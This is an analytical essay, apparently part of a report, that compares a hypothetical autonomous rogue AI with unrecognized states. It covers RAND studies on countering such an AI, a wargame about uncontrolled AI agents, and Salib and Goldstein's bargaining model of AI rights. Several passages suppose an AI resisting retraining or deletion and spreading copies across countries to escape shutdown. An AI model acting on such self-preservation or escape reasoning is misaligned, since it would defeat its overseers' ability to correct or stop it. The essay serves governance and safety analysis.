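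## Why the strategies may not transfer to an autonomous AI

In 2025 an expert from RAND, an American research organization, warned that an AI might become autonomous enough to count as "an independent actor on the global stage" (The Washington Times, 2025). States, rebel armies and gangs are also independent actors, but they consist of people who live somewhere, and nearly all their strategies for surviving without recognition depend on that.

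### No population to protect

An army that attacks a de facto state also attacks its residents, who can appeal to self-determination, the principle in international law that a people may choose its own political status. This appeal seldom wins them a state, but an attack on civilians can bring outside help, as it did in Kosovo in 1999.

An AI has no people of its own. Some philosophers think AI systems could come to have interests that matter morally, but having such interests might not protect them. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, doubt that people would grant AI systems costly protections out of kindness, because factory farming is legal and common even though many animals can suffer.

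People who depend on an AI may still defend it for their own sake. When OpenAI replaced its popular model GPT-4o in August 2025, users protested, and the company soon restored it for paying customers, but it retired the model from its chatbot early in 2026. Patients whose hospital ran on an AI would have a stronger reason to object than users who had lost a favourite tool or companion, and officials would listen to them. But the patients would be defending their treatment and might not mind which system provided it, whereas Karabakh's Armenians had no substitute for their homes.

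### Machines on other people's land

The rulers of a de facto state make the law where they live, but an AI runs on machines governed by someone else's law, which currently treats the AI as property. Salib and Goldstein point out that an owner may modify or delete its AI at will, and they expect the government to side with the owner if the AI resists. An AI therefore has less legal protection than a gang leader, who can still own a house and hire a lawyer.

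An AI could reduce this weakness by running in several places. Current models such as Claude and ChatGPT already run across multiple data centres, as Vox notes. A system with copies in several countries would survive a raid in one, and police in one country have no general right to enter a data centre in another. Every machine would still have a host state, though, so the AI would remain within governments' reach, but more of them would have to act.

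*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three extreme measures that the United States might in theory take quickly and alone if local measures had failed.

| Measure | Why it might fail | What it could cost |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear explosions in space, to damage electronics with an electromagnetic pulse | Buildings and modern equipment offer uncertain but possibly substantial protection | The power and communications that people need to recover, and perhaps a nuclear war |
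| Shutting down much of the internet | The network has too many alternative routes, and a shutdown would not remove the AI from machines it already used | Severe disruption of essential services |
| Releasing other AI programs to crowd out or delete the rogue system | The idea is speculative, and programs under strict human control might be too weak | The new programs might escape control as well |

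Vermeer estimates that exposing a tenth of the world's land to a strong pulse would take about 150 nuclear explosions, which other nuclear powers would have trouble telling from a first strike. He thinks the third measure is more likely to work than the others, but finds none of them reliable. He concludes that governments should above all prevent a crisis, and should plan joint responses before one occurs.

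Vermeer deliberately left out local measures, such as cutting the power to a data centre, and any attempt to deter or persuade an AI. He also assumed a system that had spread worldwide, threatened people on a huge scale and could survive without human maintenance. An AI that still needed technicians to replace its failed hardware would be much weaker. His pessimism therefore applies to the worst case, and is weak evidence about whether a host state could stop an AI earlier.

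### Who makes a promise and who has to keep it

When a de facto state signs a ceasefire, both sides know which soldiers have to stop shooting. Its president may lose power a month later, but the territory and most of the army will remain, and the next president will inherit the agreement.

An AI lacks this continuity. Suppose an AI borrows money and makes ten copies of itself, and its host then retrains the original. It is unclear whether the debt belongs to the original, to one of the copies or to all eleven. Salib and Goldstein leave open how to count AI systems, but suggest that copies with identical goals would act as a single decision-maker if they could coordinate.

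On that view, an AI's copies might be more united than most rebel movements. Some units of Colombia's FARC rejected its 2016 peace agreement and kept fighting, although they had served under the same command for years. Identical copies would have less reason to split, so a promise from one might be good evidence of what the others would do. But this would hold only until someone altered one of them or different experiences gave them different aims.

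The other party to a deal could partly avoid the problem by relying on property. An AI might leave a deposit with a third party, who would keep it if any copy broke the agreement. Courts similarly deal with companies that split or merge by working out who received the assets. A deposit could secure a loan or a delivery date, but no deposit would be large enough to secure a promise never to attack a power grid.

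### One parent state or many opponents

Nagorno-Karabakh's main opponent was Azerbaijan, and most other governments stayed out of the fighting. An AI that spread through the world's computers might become a common enemy of all governments.

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) describes a two-hour RAND exercise that tested how the US government might respond to such a threat. RAND ran it four times, beginning in spring 2025, with a total of 50 participants playing the president's senior security advisers. Seventeen were current or former US officials, and the rest were analysts.

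At first the participants knew only that a cyberattack on vehicles, robots and utilities had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later in the scenario, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible. The agents had spread worldwide and were taking over factories.

The participants' preferred response depended on whom they blamed. They would have treated an attack by China as an act of war and mobilized to forestall Chinese action elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait. Against terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. Against a rogue AI, they wanted China's rapid help in locking down networks. The United States could hardly mobilize against China while asking for its help, so if it guessed wrong in the first days, it might lose an essential partner. Suspicion between rivals could therefore protect an AI even if they all wanted to stop it.

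Some measures made sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised. Once the AI's role was clear, all four groups considered cooperation with China vital and wanted a back channel set up in advance. But participants also asked for ways to deter China and other states from exploiting the crisis.

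The exercise had nobody playing the Chinese government, so it tested only one side's willingness to cooperate. The organizers also told participants for certain who was responsible, which real investigators might take months to establish. The AI in the scenario never communicated. An AI that offered one government a cure for a disease, or a rival's military secrets, would put much more strain on a coalition.

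Governments might also disagree about when to act. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found no common framework for analysing loss of control and no clear threshold for an emergency response. It recommends that governments agree on a definition and consider making companies report incidents. A UN panel has since published a definition, but it does not commit any government to act. Disagreement could delay a response, and Somani and colleagues warn that containment may fail if an AI gains control of significant resources before anyone detects it.

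Rivalry between states has helped breakaway territories such as Abkhazia survive, and a government might similarly shelter an AI that harmed only its rivals. But the government would have to trust the AI not to turn on it later, a danger Abkhazia never posed to Russia. Governments are most likely to unite against an AI that openly attacks all of them, and least likely to do so against one that sells them something useful.

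### Legal rights as a basis for peace

Law professor Salib and philosopher Goldstein argue that AI systems would have less reason to fight people if the law let them make contracts, own property and sue those who harmed them. Their argument concerns moderately powerful systems, which people cannot reliably control but could defeat in a fight. It does not depend on the systems being conscious.

The argument starts with a game between AIs and humans under present law. If a company owns an AI whose goals partly differ from its own, the company has good reason to replace or reprogram it, and the AI has reason to resist. Each side can attack the other or leave it alone. In this table, the AIs' payoff comes first.

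| | Humans attack | Humans leave AIs alone |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
| AIs leave humans alone | 0 / 5,000 | 3,000 / 3,000 |

If humans attack, AIs get 1,000 by fighting back and nothing by staying peaceful. If humans leave them alone, AIs get 5,000 by attacking and only 3,000 by staying peaceful. AIs therefore do better by attacking in either case, and so do humans. The result is a prisoner's dilemma in which both attack and get 1,000, although peace would have given each of them 3,000.

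A legal right not to be deleted would not reliably prevent war between people and AIs. Suppose people still made AIs work for them but treated them better. To prevent a revolt, they would have to leave the AIs more than the 1,000 that a war would bring. People would also need to keep more than 3,000 for themselves, since they could get that much by leaving the AIs alone. They can meet both conditions with 5,000 to divide, but not with 3,999. People might also withdraw the right later, and AIs would know this.

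A treaty not to attack each other would not be credible either, because a successful attack might leave no court to enforce it. Salib and Goldstein propose ordinary contracts instead. For example, an AI might invent a vaccine in return for computing time to use as it liked. Each deal would be small enough for a court to enforce and would leave both sides better off. If each side gained 3 from every deal, each would gain 5,001 from 1,667 deals, slightly more than from a successful surprise attack.

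Under this scheme, AIs would have no right to reproduce, improve themselves or keep their activities private, because those rights could suddenly change the balance of power. Property would also give AIs something to lose, so courts could punish them for fraud or violence.

In a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, Salib and Goldstein note that corporations and nation-states already have such rights. Taiwan is a closer precedent because it has similar rights in the United States without recognition. But Salib and Goldstein's plan needs potential enemies to respect each other's rights, and Taiwan received its rights from its protector, not from China, the government most likely to attack it.

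### Objections to the bargain

Even with these rights, war would remain a stable outcome in the model, as Salib and Goldstein acknowledge, because neither side wants to be trading peacefully when the other attacks. Their payoffs determine how confident each side would have to be that the other will keep trading for trade to be its better choice.

| Total value of trade to each side | Confidence needed to choose trade |
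|---|---|
| 5,001 | 99.9% |
| 6,000 | 50% |
| 10,000 | about 17% |

The numbers are illustrative, but they show that the argument is strong when trade is worth far more than victory and weak when it is worth only slightly more.

Both sides would also have to expect the relationship to last. Salib and Goldstein's simple model gives future deals the same weight as present ones. They write that discounting future deals would generally just increase the number needed before trade became the better choice. This is too optimistic, because if there is more than a 0.06 percent chance after each deal that trade will end, its expected value never reaches the 5,000 needed to make it the better choice. Olson's bandit faced a similar choice between taking everything at once and taking less over a longer period.

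Trade also requires people to have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein argue that they could still have something to sell even if AIs became better at every task. An AI whose time was extremely valuable could gain by paying people to do less valuable work, much as a surgeon who types quickly still hires a typist. But an AI, unlike a surgeon, might be able to copy itself. If running an extra copy cost less than a person needs to live on, the AI would have little reason to hire the person. A ban on copying would help only if people could enforce it. Salib and Goldstein accept that these rights would do little good once people had no comparative advantage left.

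Realist scholars of international relations hold that law has little influence on powerful states because no authority stands above them. Salib and Goldstein reply that AI companies, judges and police do act under law, and that granting rights to AIs would signal an intention to cooperate. Their reply is convincing while the courts are stronger than the AI, but less so if the AI is gaining power quickly, because of the commitment problem that also undermines bargains with separatists.

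The evidence that trade brings peace is mixed. Salib and Goldstein cite research showing less religious conflict in Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims had long traded with each other. In another study, Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. But Britain and Germany were major trading partners in 1914, and Salib and Goldstein list the First World War among conflicts arguably caused by fear of a rising power.

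Even if AIs and humans stayed at peace, AIs could lawfully earn money and use it to buy influence, and people could gradually lose power in the way Kulveit and colleagues describe, without anyone breaking a contract. Salib and Goldstein argue that the incentives for peace outweigh the danger of enriching AIs, but their model is better at estimating the risk of violent conflict than at predicting who would govern afterwards.

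### How far inferences from human organizations can reach

Evidence from unrecognized authorities is most useful for predicting how people would respond to an AI. Bankers would still worry about prosecution and ministers about rival governments. Barclays closed the accounts of Somali money-transfer firms to avoid a legal risk, and a bank would have the same reason to avoid an AI's money. The evidence would become less useful if AI systems took over bankers' and ministers' decisions.

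The same evidence is a much poorer guide to what an AI would do. Warlords and separatist presidents can die or go to prison, and they generally want things that other people understand, such as income, safety or honour. Salib and Goldstein assume that an AI would respond rationally to gains and losses, but we would still need to know what it counts as a gain. Participants in RAND's exercise wanted to know more about a rogue AI's motives before trying to communicate with it. Today's systems learn from human writing and may bargain in familiar ways. The agents that attacked Hugging Face divided up their work much as people do, but that is weak evidence that they shared human goals.

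Survival rates are the least transferable evidence. The ten-year average that Kenwick and Lemke found for territorial contenders depends on how quickly armies, alliances and government budgets change, so it can't be used to predict how long an AI would last. An explanation of why contenders survive can be more useful, because investigators can check whether its conditions apply to an AI. For example, to judge whether an AI resembled rebels with lootable minerals, investigators would need to find out who supplied its computers and electricity, and whether those suppliers could refuse.
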